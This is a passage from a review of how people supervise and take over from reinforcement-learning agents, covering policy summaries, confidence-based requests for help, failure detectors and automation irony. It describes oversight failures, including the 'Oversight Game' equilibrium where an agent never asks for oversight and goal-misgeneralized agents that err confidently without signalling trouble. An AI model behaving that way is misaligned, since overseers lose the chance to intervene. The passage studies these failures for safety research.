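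The passenger could learn about such differences by watching the agent long enough, but most of what she saw would be routine. Huang and colleagues propose showing her only the critical states, the few in which the agent's choice matters a lot.

### Finding the critical states

Huang and colleagues give two definitions of a critical state that a computer can apply. The first uses only the policy. In each state, the policy gives every action a probability π(a|s), and the entropy H measures how evenly it spreads those probabilities:

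H(s) = −Σ π(a|s) log₂ π(a|s)

With four actions, H is 0 bits if the policy always picks the same one and 2 bits if it picks all four equally often. A state is critical if H is below a threshold t. The reasoning is that a strong preference for one action suggests that the action matters.

The second definition uses the action values. A state is critical if the best action's Q exceeds the mean Q of all the actions by more than a threshold:

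max Q(s, a) − mean Q(s, a) > t

The mean is what the agent would earn on average if it chose its next action at random, so the difference is the price of one random action. Here are two invented states with four actions each:

| | Car ahead brakes hard | Empty road |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q of braking | 50 | 48 |
| Q of keeping speed | −10 | 50 |
| Q of accelerating | −20 | 49 |
| Q of changing lane | 0 | 49 |
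| Mean Q | 5 | 49 |
| Best Q minus mean Q | 45 | 1 |

With a threshold of 10, only the first state is critical. *Critical-State RL* (2026) uses almost the same quantity to choose where to train agents that use software tools. It averages over the actions of a reference policy, which need not choose them with equal probability.

The entropy definition works only if training gives the agent a reason to act randomly where its choice of action hardly matters, and ordinary training does not. On the empty road, a policy that only maximises reward would always keep its speed, because 50 is more than 49. Its entropy would be 0 there and nearly everywhere else, so almost every state would count as critical.

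Huang and colleagues therefore use maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which adds a bonus of α times the entropy to the reward at every step, so a larger α favors more randomness. The best policy then chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/α), where Q includes the later bonuses. If α is 10 and the table gives these Q values, the two definitions agree. On the empty road, the four probabilities lie between 23% and 28%, and the entropy is almost exactly 2 bits. Behind the braking car, the policy brakes 99% of the time, and the entropy is about 0.1 bits.

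Critical states may not have low entropy in agents trained in other ways. *CARL* (2025) found that its agents had higher entropy in critical states than elsewhere, contrary to the entropy definition. It suggests that these were hard decisions in which several actions looked plausible. A designer who applied the entropy test to such an agent would show users the wrong states.

Huang and colleagues found the value definition more reliable even with maximum-entropy training, because a policy can raise its entropy in ways that don't affect what the agent does. For example, if the simulator caps steering commands at some limit, the policy can vary its commands beyond that limit without changing where the car goes.

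The last step is to choose which states to show the user. The ten states with the largest differences might all come from similar near-collisions. To avoid this, Huang and colleagues ran each driving agent for 10,000 steps and kept the most critical 10% of states. They sorted these 1,000 states into ten clusters with k-means++, a standard clustering algorithm, using the output of the last hidden layer of the agent's network. This grouped states that the network represented similarly. The user then saw how the agent acted in the most critical state of each cluster.

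### What the user does with ten states

The user first decides whether to deploy the agent at all. She looks for wrong actions in states that matter, and for states the agent wrongly treats as critical, such as one where it thinks it must slow down although the car ahead is still far away. She also has to notice if an important kind of state is missing. If none of the ten states involves a red light, the agent may not have learned that red lights matter.

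Huang and colleagues give the example of a car whose critical states include red lights, a pedestrian on a crosswalk and an empty crosswalk. One user sees that stopping at an empty crosswalk is a mistake and refuses to ride. Another accepts the car but notices that none of these states involves a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, so she is ready to take over if that happens.

Once the agent is running, the argument divides every state into three cases:

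- **The user does not consider the state critical.** She does not care which action the agent takes, so she leaves it alone.
- **The state is critical both to her and by the agent's own values.** She has seen and approved what the agent does in such states, so she trusts it.
- **Only the user considers the state critical.** She overlooked this gap when she approved the agent, and she should take over immediately.

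Teaching is useful because it lets users tell the second case from the third. Without it, both look equally dangerous, so they can only take over in both or in neither.

The first case agrees with the takeover rule for a takeover of one step, but it is less convincing for longer takeovers. A robot that dithers may never enter a critical state, so a user who followed the argument would not take over. The installer of the simulated window robot sensibly did take over when the window stopped moving.

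In the third case, the evidence does not fully justify telling the user to take over. An agent whose Q values are nearly equal may still choose the right action. After ordinary training, for example, it might brake every time because braking has a slightly higher Q value, and the user would not need to take over. After maximum-entropy training, it will act almost at random in such a state, which is a good reason for alarm.

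### What the argument asks of the user

Huang and colleagues assume that the user is an expert at the task, and they acknowledge that this puts a heavy burden on her. They think the assumption is reasonable for someone who supervises a self-driving car or factory robots, but perhaps not for more complex tasks.

Experts can also be wrong about what a good agent should do. The cooling agent BCOOLER saved energy with some decisions that looked wasteful. An experienced operator who saw one of them in a summary might well have marked it as a mistake.

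Huang and colleagues leave open whether to trust an agent that performs very well but has critical states that make no sense. They suspect the user should not, because the agent will probably fail in unfamiliar conditions. That seems right for a car that always stops at empty crosswalks, but the example of BCOOLER suggests that the user should first ask whether the agent has found something the expert missed.

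The user must also generalise from ten states to all the others. To apply the third case, she has to judge that the present state is not critical by the agent's values. The screen doesn't show this, so she can only go by whether she remembers a similar state among the ten. A state can be missing from the ten for several reasons, and only one of them, the agent's failure to learn that the state matters, is a reason to take over. The state may also have been absent from the 10,000 recorded steps, shared a cluster with a more critical state, or fallen outside the top 10%, a quota that is the same for every agent. If 15% of an agent's states are truly critical, this quota leaves out a third of them even when the agent's values are perfect.

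Failures in rare situations are hard to teach. If an agent fails once in 100,000 episodes, 10,000 steps of ordinary running will almost certainly not include the situation that causes the failure. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that builds examples for conditions different from those in training, which could help if the designers know which conditions to try. The isolated failures that Lin and colleagues found are harder still to teach, because a user who saw one would learn little about where to expect the next.

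Designers could choose better examples of an agent's behaviour if they knew how users generalise from them. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz et al., 2019) considers two ways users might do this. In imitation learning, users assume the agent will act as it did in the most similar example. In inverse reinforcement learning, they infer the agent's goal, then predict how it will pursue that goal in the new state.

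Lage and colleagues wrote two programs, one for each way of reasoning, to predict how an agent would move on a grid of coloured squares, and chose summaries to suit each program. On nine test states, the programs predicted between 78% and 100% of the actions from summaries chosen for them, but between 11% and 22% from summaries chosen for the other program. A good summary for one kind of learner can be almost useless for another. People doing the same task got under 40% right with either kind of summary, compared with 20% for guessing.

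Users reason in different ways. In a task about HIV treatment, 78% of Lage and colleagues' participants described copying from similar examples. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, asked 25 people to explain their predictions about simple simulated robots, and 15 reasoned mainly about rewards and costs. She also notes that in earlier work there seemed to be a limit to how well people learned nuanced policies from demonstrations, even with several teaching aids.

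Users also have to be willing to study. In an initial survey by Shen and colleagues, 59% of participants said they rarely or never checked the release notes for self-driving software. As an alternative, Shen and colleagues suggest a preview, in which the user drives the car herself while a program shows what the new autopilot would do at each moment, without controlling anything. This takes less extra time than a lesson, but it shows her only the situations she happens to drive through.

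What she learns also goes out of date when the policy changes, and BCOOLER's policy could change every day. For agents that are updated occasionally, *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) found that it helped users judge a change to see the old and new versions side by side in situations where they act differently.

### HIGHLIGHTS

A single state can be hard to interpret, because one frame of a car in traffic does not show where the car came from or what happens next. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, show short clips instead. They argue that a user who can anticipate how a self-driving car will behave in different situations will be readier to take control where it may perform badly. They compare their summaries to the videos that sports scouts make of players, except that the summaries should include failures as well as successes.

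HIGHLIGHTS ranks states by a measure of importance:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

Amir and Amir tested it on agents that played the video game Ms. Pac-Man. Their algorithm runs the agent through 50 simulated games and calculates the importance of each state as it arises. Once the summary has five clips, the algorithm replaces the least important clip whenever it finds a more important state. Each clip covers 40 states and ends ten states after the important one. The algorithm waits at least 50 states before it considers another clip, so that the clips don't overlap.

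A user would learn little from five clips of the same kind of emergency. The variant HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore compares each new state with the most similar state already in the summary, and replaces that state's clip only if the new state is more important. A less important clip can stay in the summary because it shows something different. HIGHLIGHTS is still a standard baseline, and *From Actions to Words* (2025), which presents summaries in text, used it as one in its user study.

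Subtracting the worst Q instead of the mean can give a state with only one bad action the same importance as a state with only one good action. Suppose that in one state, three actions have a Q of 50 and the fourth has −50. In another state, one action has a Q of 50 and the other three have −50. HIGHLIGHTS gives both states an importance of 100. The definition by Huang and colleagues gives 25 for the first and 75 for the second, which makes more sense for a user who may need to take over, because the agent has only one good action in the second state. The problem grows with the number of actions. Huang and colleagues' driving agents could change their steering by any amount within a range, which the researchers divided into 200 actions to compute critical states. With so many actions, at least one is likely to be very bad in almost any traffic. Amir and Amir acknowledge that their measure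 may not make sense when there are many actions, since an agent would never consider the worst one.

Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, report another weakness. They ranked whole episodes of a simulated spacecraft landing by their average on the same measure. The top five all ran to the 1,000-step limit, with an average reward of 117. When they multiplied each state's importance by its closeness to the goal, estimated from V(s), the top five averaged 319 steps and a reward of 207.

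The new measure is better for their purpose, which is to explain why an agent's best path is the best, but it is probably worse for takeover. V(s) is low where the agent is heading for trouble, so the measure gives a lower rank to the states that the user most needs to see.

Both HIGHLIGHTS and the value definition depend on the agent's own Q values, which are likely to be wrong where the agent is weak. An agent that has never learned that red lights matter may have nearly equal Q values at a red light, so HIGHLIGHTS would leave red lights out. Amir and Amir recognise that poor agents may miss states that people consider important, and suggest combining the values of several agents. Huang and colleagues want the user to treat the omission as a warning, which she can do only if she notices it.

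*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) provides some evidence of how far to trust these values. It tested a critic, a network that learns to predict how well things will go from each state, on 195 pairs of actions that differed in their estimated chance of success. The critic ranked the better action first in 57% of the pairs. Its accuracy was 53% on the half with the smallest differences in predicted value and 71% on the quarter with the largest. This supports choosing states with large differences, although the critic was still wrong on nearly three in ten of those pairs. Some of the apparent errors may be noise, because each estimate of success came from only three trial runs.

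An accurate summary can also miss a weakness. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that *HIGHLIGHTS* summaries of two agents may look alike if the agents behave similarly in the most important states, even when one agent is much better overall.

### Summaries chosen for takeover

Menkes and colleagues design their summaries specifically for a user who can take over from the agent. They record many episodes of the agent and look for the small subset that would teach the user the most. To judge a candidate subset, they train a program on it alone and check how well the program models the agent's behaviour in other episodes. The program stands in for a user who has seen only the summary.

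They propose three scores:

| Score | What the program learns | How they calculate it | Better when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Uncertainty | Q values, with several networks | variance among these networks, divided by the variance among networks trained on all the episodes | lower |
| 2. Q-value reconstruction | Q values, with several networks | squared difference between the average Q of these networks and of those trained on all the episodes | lower |
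| 3. Policy likelihood | which action the agent takes | average logarithm of the probability that the program gives to the agent's actual action | higher |

They average each score over the unseen episodes. They do not assume access to the agent's own Q values, so they use the networks trained on all the episodes instead.

The first score assumes that the networks disagree in complex situations, and that a good summary should include such situations to reduce the disagreement. But if all the networks learn from the same five misleading episodes, they may agree on the wrong answer. The division also removes some of the intended emphasis on complex situations, because doubling the variance counts the same on an empty road as in heavy traffic. The second score, unlike the first, penalises wrong answers. Menkes and colleagues suggest that the third may be closest to how people learn from a summary,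 by imitation, and it is the only one they have tested on the takeover task.

They cannot try every subset, because with 1,000 recorded episodes there are about eight trillion ways to choose five. Instead, they use a genetic algorithm, which starts with random subsets and improves them over many rounds. Each round keeps some of the subsets with good scores, combines episodes from pairs of good subsets to make new ones, and adds some entirely new subsets. This usually finds a good summary but does not guarantee the best. They chose five episodes partly because people in a pilot study found seven too many.

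### Why the most faithful summary may be a poor guide

Lage and colleagues aim to choose the summary from which a user could best reconstruct the agent's whole policy. Menkes and colleagues object that this can waste the user's attention. Their example is again the car that changes lanes for no reason on an empty road. Empty roads may be common, so a summary that helps the user predict these harmless lane changes scores well, but knowing about them would not help the user decide when to take over.

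The same objection applies to their third score. Suppose that 95% of the unseen states are empty road and 5% are dangerous merges. Summary A helps a little with the empty road, and summary B helps a lot with the merges:

| | Probability given to the agent's action, empty road | Probability given to the agent's action, merges | Score 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summary A | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.52 |
| Summary B | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.66 |

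The algorithm picks A because A scores higher. The user then gets slightly better at predicting harmless lane changes, but can only guess what the agent will do when it merges.

The score did better in Menkes and colleagues' own test, where users with high-scoring summaries made better choices about when to take over. Their agent drove badly throughout one of four lanes, a situation common enough to affect the average. The score would be less helpful for a weak region that the agent rarely enters.

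One remedy is to weight each state by how much is at stake in it. If the weights are the differences in Q from the earlier example, 1 for the empty road and 45 for the merges, the weighted averages are −0.64 for A and −0.28 for B, so the algorithm picks B. Lage and colleagues likewise suggest combining reconstruction with measures of importance or with a search for the agent's blind spots. But the weights need to come from a source other than the agent. If they come from the agent's own Q values, a merge that it wrongly rates as harmless will count as little as the empty road.

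## The view that the agent must ask for help

Even a user who has learned an agent's weak regions has to be watching when it enters one, which is a lot to expect of someone who supervises several machines or has other work to do. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) object in *ThriftyDAgger* that a person who decides when to step in must monitor the robot continuously, which becomes impractical when a few people look after many robots. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Learning to run a power network with trust* that constant vigilance may be physiologically impossible.

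The alternative is for the agent to monitor itself. It keeps control where it is likely to do well and asks the user to take over where it is not, so the user can do something else in the meantime. On this view, handover is safe if the requests come before the failures, leave the user enough time to respond, and are rare enough that she doesn't start ignoring them. The user also needs a much less detailed mental model of the agent. Marot and colleagues argue that even an imperfect agent could become trustworthy this way, because the user would know when to take over.

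All of this depends on whether an agent can tell that it is about to fail.

### Four measures of confidence

Crockett, Ruvane and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-in-the-loop Control Handover via Confidence-Aware Autonomy*, compared four ways to decide when an agent should ask for help. Their agent was a simulated robot dog that looked for a tennis ball in a maze of 5 by 12 squares and had to avoid a trap. It could face in eight directions, so there were 480 possible states. At each step it turned left, turned right or moved forward. It earned 100 points for reaching the ball, lost 100 for entering the trap, and lost 1 for every other step.

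The agent learned by Q-learning, which keeps a table with an estimated Q value for each action in each state and revises an entry whenever the agent tries that action. All four measures come from this table or its history:

| Measure | What it calculates | When the agent asks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visit count | number of training episodes that passed through the state | few visits |
| Choice difficulty | best Q minus second-best Q | small gap |
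| Gaussian choice difficulty | the same gap, but between optimistic (90th percentile) values, based on the mean and spread of each Q estimate in training | small gap |
| Historical upper confidence bound | distance between the current Q estimate and an optimistic value drawn from its 20 latest estimates | large distance |

For the last measure, the software repeatedly picks three of the 20 estimates at random and averages them. The 90th percentile of these averages is the upper bound. The more the estimate has been fluctuating, the further the bound lies from it. The measure tracks how stable an estimate is, so an estimate that has settled on the wrong number will also look reliable.

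In the invented driving example from the previous section, the best two actions differ by 1 on the empty road and by 50 behind the braking car. An agent that used choice difficulty would therefore ask for help on the empty road, where a one-step takeover can gain almost nothing. Crockett and colleagues saw the same problem in the maze, where the measure underrated states in which two actions were about equally good and both led to the ball. The measure also has some merit, because it may prompt a request at a red light if the agent has never learned that red lights matter. But the gap between the best two actions is not enough to distinguish a harmless choice from one that the agent doesn't understand.

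### How many of the requests were needed

Crockett and colleagues trained a policy in each of 200 mazes, with the ball and trap in random places, and stopped the training early so that the policies would make mistakes. They counted an action as right if following the policy from there led to the ball within 30 actions. On average, 91.8% of actions were right. For each measure, they set the threshold so that the agent would ask for help in the 15% of states where its confidence was lowest.

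The historical upper confidence bound did best. It triggered a request for 82.7% of wrong actions and no request for 90.9% of right ones. Choice difficulty triggered a request for 67.3% of wrong actions, and its Gaussian variant for 28.9%, which is only about twice the share that picking 15% of states at random would catch. Visit counts did worst overall. The most-visited states lay around the robot's starting point, so the robot counted as confident near the start and unconfident far away, however good its policy was.

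For the best measure, these percentages give the following picture of 1,000 choices, one per state:

| | Right action | Wrong action | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent asks | 84 | 68 | 152 |
| Agent does not ask | 834 | 14 | 848 |
| Total | 918 | 82 | 1,000 |

Only 68 of the 152 requests (45%) are needed, partly because of the 15% quota. With only 82 wrong actions to find, even a perfect measure could not get above 55%. The user learns more from the absence of a request, since only 14 of the 848 unflagged actions (1.7%) are wrong. These percentages are shares of states. The robot rarely entered the states where its confidence was low, so it asked for help at only about 3.2% of its steps.

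Crockett and colleagues also report an F1 score of 94.4% for this measure. F1 combines two proportions, here the share of unflagged actions that were right and the share of right actions that went unflagged. A robot that never asked for help would score higher, at 95.7%, because nearly all its actions are right anyway. The 82.7% is much better evidence that the measure works.

Whether such requests are good enough depends on the price of a failure. Suppose, as in the worked example earlier, that a takeover loses 4 and the user fails 1% of the time when she has control. Suppose also that every wrong action by the agent leads to a failure. Her average loss per choice is then:

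| | A failure loses 100 | A failure loses 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She never takes over | 8.2 | 820 |
| She always takes over | 5 | 104 |
| She takes over when the agent asks | 2.2 | 156 |

In the first column, following the requests is easily the best of the three. In the second, she would do better to ignore them and always take over, because the 14 unflagged errors account for most of her loss. The takeover rule gives the same answer, since an unflagged action has a 1.7% chance of being wrong, which is above her threshold of 1.04% for a loss of 10,000. A detector that is good enough for a warehouse robot can therefore be useless for a car.

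### The study with seven users

Crockett and colleagues then asked seven people to supervise the robot while playing a card-matching game on a second monitor. Each person did two rounds of two minutes each. In one, they could take over whenever they liked by pressing the space bar. In the other, the robot beeped when it reached a low-confidence state and waited for them to enter an action. It then carried on by itself if its confidence in the next state was high enough, and otherwise beeped again.

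The robot found an average of 24.0 balls when it asked for help and 19.3 when the user had to decide when to help. People also matched more cards when it asked, 19.1 against 16.9, but this difference was not statistically significant. All seven participants said that the round without requests took more mental effort. Those who often checked the robot did worse at the card game, and those who concentrated on the cards left the robot stuck for longer.

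The direction of these results is plausible, but the statistics are hard to trust. The paper describes the design as between-subjects, meaning each person sees only one condition, but everyone saw both. It reports 13 degrees of freedom for its tests, but seven people who each did both rounds would give 6, and two separate groups of seven would give 12. The tests were also one-sided, which makes it easier for a difference in the predicted direction to reach significance.

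The task also suited requests because the robot could wait. A slow answer wasted a few seconds of a two-minute round, whereas an agent driving a car cannot stop the traffic while it waits.

### Unfamiliar states and risky ones

An agent may need help because the current state is unlike any it has seen, or because the state is familiar but hard. Hoque and colleagues give their robot a separate trigger for requesting help in each case. The robot learned by imitating people, not by reinforcement learning, but its trigger for hard states uses a Q value like those of a reinforcement-learning agent.

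The robot measures novelty using several copies of its policy, each trained on a different random sample of the human demonstrations. The copies tend to disagree in states that the demonstrations don't cover, so the spread of their actions measures novelty. A separate network estimates the discounted probability that the robot will reach its goal from the current state, and risk is 1 minus this estimate. The robot asks for help if either novelty or risk exceeds its threshold. The risk estimate is unreliable in unfamiliar states, so the robot asks for help in those states whatever the estimated risk.

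The user sets a budget, such as 1% of steps, and the software places each threshold so that this share of the states visited so far exceeds it. In a test with a 1% budget, novelty prompted requests at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%. This is convenient, but it makes the thresholds depend on how busy the user is, whereas the takeover rule would set them by how bad a failure would be.

Control returns to the robot only when its chosen action is close to the user's and the estimated risk of its current state is below the median of the states visited so far. This standard is stricter than the one for keeping control, in line with the takeover rule, and it spares the user a series of short takeovers.

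Ten people used the method to supervise three simulated robots, each of which had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. Hoque and colleagues compared it with two earlier methods, in which the robot asks when it predicts that its action will differ from the user's, and with leaving the decision to the user:

| What prompts a takeover | Takeovers | Rings threaded | Card pairs found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
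| The user's own judgement | 10.6 | 5.1 | did not play |
| Predicted difference in actions | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| Predicted difference, with longer takeovers | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| Novelty or risk | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

This is better evidence for the view than the maze study. The people who used their own judgement could watch the robots all the time, with no card game to distract them, yet they threaded little more than half as many rings as those who waited for novelty and risk requests. But the second row shows that poor requests can be worse than none. A large difference between two actions doesn't matter when the gripper is moving through empty space, so many of those requests were probably unnecessary, and they kept interrupting people's card game.

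The advantage of requests disappeared with a single robot. When someone watched one robot and stepped in at will, the robot succeeded in 20 out of 20 trials, the same as when it requested help based on novelty and risk. The case for requests is therefore strongest when the user has several agents to look after or another task to do.

### Training an agent to decide when to ask

Both triggers above are rules of thumb chosen in advance. In *Policy Optimization Under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, Xue, An and Yan (2025) instead train a second agent, the gating agent, to decide when to call the user.

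A stretch of simulated driving shows how two triggers for requesting help can fail. At one point the car was heading in a dangerous direction, but a trigger based on uncertainty gave a low probability of asking for help, because dangerous regions can have low uncertainty once the agent has visited them a few times. A second trigger, trained to copy when people had intervened, was likely to ask for help in a safe state, probably because people are overcautious near hazards.

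The gating agent has its own Q values for two actions, calling the user and leaving the driving agent in control, and it calls her when calling has the higher value. Two kinds of feedback train it. After each request, she says whether the state was worth an intervention. After driving for a few steps, she says whether this stretch went better than her previous one. She can make both judgements without the time pressure of deciding whether to take the wheel. But she judges only the requests the gating agent makes, so it gets no direct feedback when it fails to call her in a dangerous state.

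Xue and colleagues tested the method, called AGSA, with students who had little or no experience of the driving simulator. People were involved in 7,900 of the 20,000 training steps, compared with all 20,000 for two methods that required constant watching. The total number of collisions and departures from the road was also lower, at 51 against 63 and 64. The participants rated their mental concentration at 1.6 out of 5 with AGSA, and at 4.5 and 4.7 with the other two methods.

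These requests happened only during training. In the final test, the car had no one to ask and completed 40% of its drives, compared with 19% for the best rival. AGSA therefore shows that requests can replace constant watching while an agent learns, but it doesn't show how well the gating agent would work for someone using a fully trained agent. People were involved in about 40% of training steps, which would be far too often for a user.

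### Alarms that use up attention

A user who gets too many requests will stop responding to them. Marot and colleagues accounted for this in a 2021 competition for agents that operate a simulated power network. The agents acted every five minutes for a week at a time, while an opponent disconnected power lines about once a day. A run failed if the network could no longer meet demand somewhere.

An agent could send the operator an alarm that named one of three areas of the network. Each alarm needed and used up one unit of an attention budget, which refilled at 1.5 units a day to a maximum of three. An alarm counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the failure, and 35 minutes was ideal. A later alarm would leave the operator no time to study the problem, and an earlier one would not be specific enough. An agent scored 100 for avoiding failure, up to 100 for failing after a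 good alarm, and −200 for failing without one.

The best agent kept the network running in 16 of 24 weeks and gave a valid alarm before five of its eight failures. In the other three, its alarm came too late to count, about ten minutes before the failure. The runner-up gave valid alarms before four of eight failures. Both agents were partly rule-based. The winner used a neural network to predict the effects of its actions, looked as many as four steps ahead, and sent an alarm only if it found no sequence of actions that would relieve an overload.

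The agent averaged 0.63 alarms a day, or about 80 over the roughly 130 days that it kept the network running. It gave a valid warning before five failures. Some of the other alarms may still have been justified, because the agent could have been in real danger and escaped it. No operator took part in the competition, so nobody knows how a person would have responded to this rate of alarms, or whether a takeover would have saved the network.

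Marot and colleagues also tried simple alarm rules on two agents of their own. One did nothing, and the other was an expert system that corrected problems as they arose. Both failed in all 24 scenarios. A rule that sent an alarm when one line was out and another was overloaded worked in 14 scenarios for the passive agent and 10 for the expert. A more elaborate rule raised these figures to 21 and 13. The expert solved the easy problems itself, so many of the alarms were unnecessary and used up the budget. Its remaining failures had more complicated causes, which the rules could not detect. If this holds more widely, warnings will get harder to produce as agents improve.

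### When more autonomy does no harm

In these systems, a designer decides what should prompt a request. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, ask when the choice can be left to the agent. At each step in their model, the agent chooses to play (act on its own) or ask, and the user simultaneously chooses to trust or oversee. If the agent asks and the user oversees, she can replace its action or shut it down. In the other three cases, the agent's action goes ahead. She cannot override an agent that plays, so her safety depends on whether it asks.

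Their main result gives a condition under which she need not worry when the agent asks less. It assumes that the two are in a Markov potential game. In such a game, a change in either player's policy alters that player's own value by the same amount as it alters a shared quantity, Φ. Each player's value can then be split into two parts:

V(agent) = Φ + U(agent)

V(user) = Φ + U(user)

U(agent) depends only on the user's policy, and U(user) only on the agent's. Suppose the agent switches from asking to playing in one state without lowering its own value. U(agent) stays the same because the user's policy hasn't changed, so Φ cannot have fallen. The user's value changes by the change in Φ plus the change in U(user), so the user is no worse off if U(user) doesn't fall either.

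Overman and Bayati call this last condition the ask-burden assumption. It means that being asked doesn't benefit the user except through its effect on the shared quantity. This is usually reasonable, because requests are a nuisance, but it could fail for a user who needs regular takeovers to stay in practice.

The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the agent and the user the same reward, with penalties for unsafe actions, for asking and for overseeing. The result is then almost trivial, since whatever benefits one also benefits the other. If each of their rewards differs from a common reward by up to κ at each step, the user can lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ) when the agent stops asking. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, this limit is 400κ, so small differences between their rewards could matter a lot.

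The shared reward also permits a bad outcome in which the agent never asks, the user always trusts, and unsafe actions go ahead. Neither has a reason to change, because asking achieves nothing and incurs a penalty when the user always trusts, and overseeing achieves nothing when the agent never asks. Overman and Bayati prove that a safe arrangement exists whenever safety is possible, but the two players could still settle into the unsafe one. In practice, a user who stops answering requests could train an adaptive agent to stop making them.

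That didn't happen in their experiments. In the first, they took a policy that had learned to cross a grid and added lava to its route. The agent and a simulated user then learned when to ask and when to oversee, and unsafe moves fell from about 15% to zero. In the second, two copies of a language model learned the two roles in office-style tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. In risky states, the agent asked 99.4% of the time and the overseer stepped in 99.8% of the time. In safe states, the rates were 3.9% and 2.7%. No people took part in either experiment.

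### Confident error

The theorem concerns the true values of playing and asking, not the agent's estimates of them. An agent that overestimates how well it will do alone will play when it should ask, and the theorem does not protect the user from this mistake. In the grid, the agent learned to ask near lava only after being penalised for entering it during training. An agent that meets a new hazard has not yet been penalised for it.

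The main objection to relying on an agent to ask for help is that its estimates of its own reliability are worst in unfamiliar states, where it is also most likely to fail. Goal misgeneralization is a particularly difficult case for this approach. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines it as a failure in which an agent keeps its skills in an unfamiliar setting but pursues the wrong goal. Such an agent doesn't hesitate or flounder, so it shows few of the usual signs of trouble.

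Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether asking for help can fix goal misgeneralization. They used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to reach a coin. If the coin is always at the end of the level in training, the agent can learn to head for the end of the level instead, and may run past the coin when it is moved. Trinh and Nguyen trained agents with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, and tried several rules for when to ask a supervisor for help.

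With the rules based on the agent's internal state, the agents asked for help only after they had made mistakes. Further investigation suggested that their networks did not represent the coin at all. If so, no confidence measure calculated from those networks could have detected that the coin was in the wrong place.

In the same experiment, asking for help consistently improved performance even though the requests came late, which partly answers the objection. Late requests are useful where mistakes can be reversed. A robot that has gone down the wrong corridor can still turn back, and a chiller plant has some time before a building gets hot. But a request is useless once a car has entered a junction on red.

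Another reply is to combine signals with different weaknesses, as Hoque and colleagues did with novelty and risk. The novelty signal might well have flagged a moved coin if the copies of the policy had chosen different actions. But if all of them had learned to run to the end of the level, they would have chosen the same wrong action.

### Detectors outside the policy

Much recent work on robots adds a separate failure detector, which could request help for the agent. The robots in these tests typically use vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Such models usually learn from demonstrations, so the results may not apply to agents trained by reinforcement learning.

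*SAFE* (2025) trains a detector on recorded attempts, each labelled as a success or a failure. The detector then gives a running score for how likely the current attempt is to fail. The paper tests it on tasks it has never seen, which is the right test because a detector that works only on familiar tasks would help little against confident error. But the detector reads the policy's hidden states, which are the numbers inside the policy's network. If those leave out something important, as they seem to have left out the coin, the detector cannot find it either.

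*Sentinel*, a monitor described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), needs a set of successful attempts and a description of the task, but no examples of failure. Its first check compares the robot's successive plans, because plans that keep contradicting each other may mean the robot is about to collide with something. A robot can also follow consistent plans without getting closer to finishing the task, so the second check uses a vision-language model to answer questions about its progress from video. An agent that ran smoothly past its coin would probably pass the first check. The second is more likely to catch it, because it relies on a task description written by a person rather than on the goal the agent learned in training.

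*FailBench* (2026) examines how well such models judge robots, comparing thirteen failure detectors on recordings from several sources. It argues that earlier benchmarks each tested a detector on one robot, one family of tasks and one definition of failure, so a good score might not carry over to another robot. It traces the detectors' errors to the visual evidence they need, which differs between coarse movements of an object and physical contact. A video can clearly show that a cup has moved across a table without clearly showing whether the gripper has a firm hold. Directing the model to the part of the recording that decided the outcome improved detection. Requesting a handover is harder than judging a finished recording, because the warning must come while there is still time to act.

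*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) surveys safety in robots that handle objects and lists uncertainty-triggered intervention among the methods that are still immature. That seems fair given the evidence here. An agent's requests for help clearly benefit people who have other things to do, but the best results come from mazes, simulated pegs and tasks in which the robot can wait.

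A user can keep watching for errors that the agent doesn't flag, but staying attentive gets harder as the agent's requests improve. In the maze, the agent's action was right in 98% of the states where it did not ask, which gives a user little reason to watch for the other 2%. Marot and colleagues warn that operators who have stopped monitoring don't know what or where the problem is when they suddenly have to step in.

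## The view that safety must not depend on a prompt takeover

Bainbridge (1983) gave the same warning as Marot and colleagues about operators who have stopped monitoring. Writing about process plants and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation*, decades before learned agents controlled them, she argued that automation leaves people with the rare, hard cases while taking away the practice and attention those cases need.

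People who hold this view go further than she did. They want the system to be able to reach a fallback state (a low-risk condition such as a controlled stop) whether or not the user responds.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge argues that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible, and the operators get whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. With a learned agent, nobody chooses what the operators get, because it depends on where training failed to produce a good policy.

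An operator's skill fades when she only watches the process. Experienced operators bring a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while inexperienced ones make it swing above and below the target. After a long time only watching, an expert may be inexperienced again. If the process swings after she takes over, she can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or she has misjudged her own action. She also takes over mainly when something is wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

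The operator's knowledge fades too. Bainbridge argues that people recall best what they use often, and that they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. She mentions a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

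A person who takes over also needs to know what the process is doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it. Someone who has to act within seconds has much less information about it.

Operators can't reliably solve this by watching the automation all the time. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happened. An alarm can monitor the automation instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

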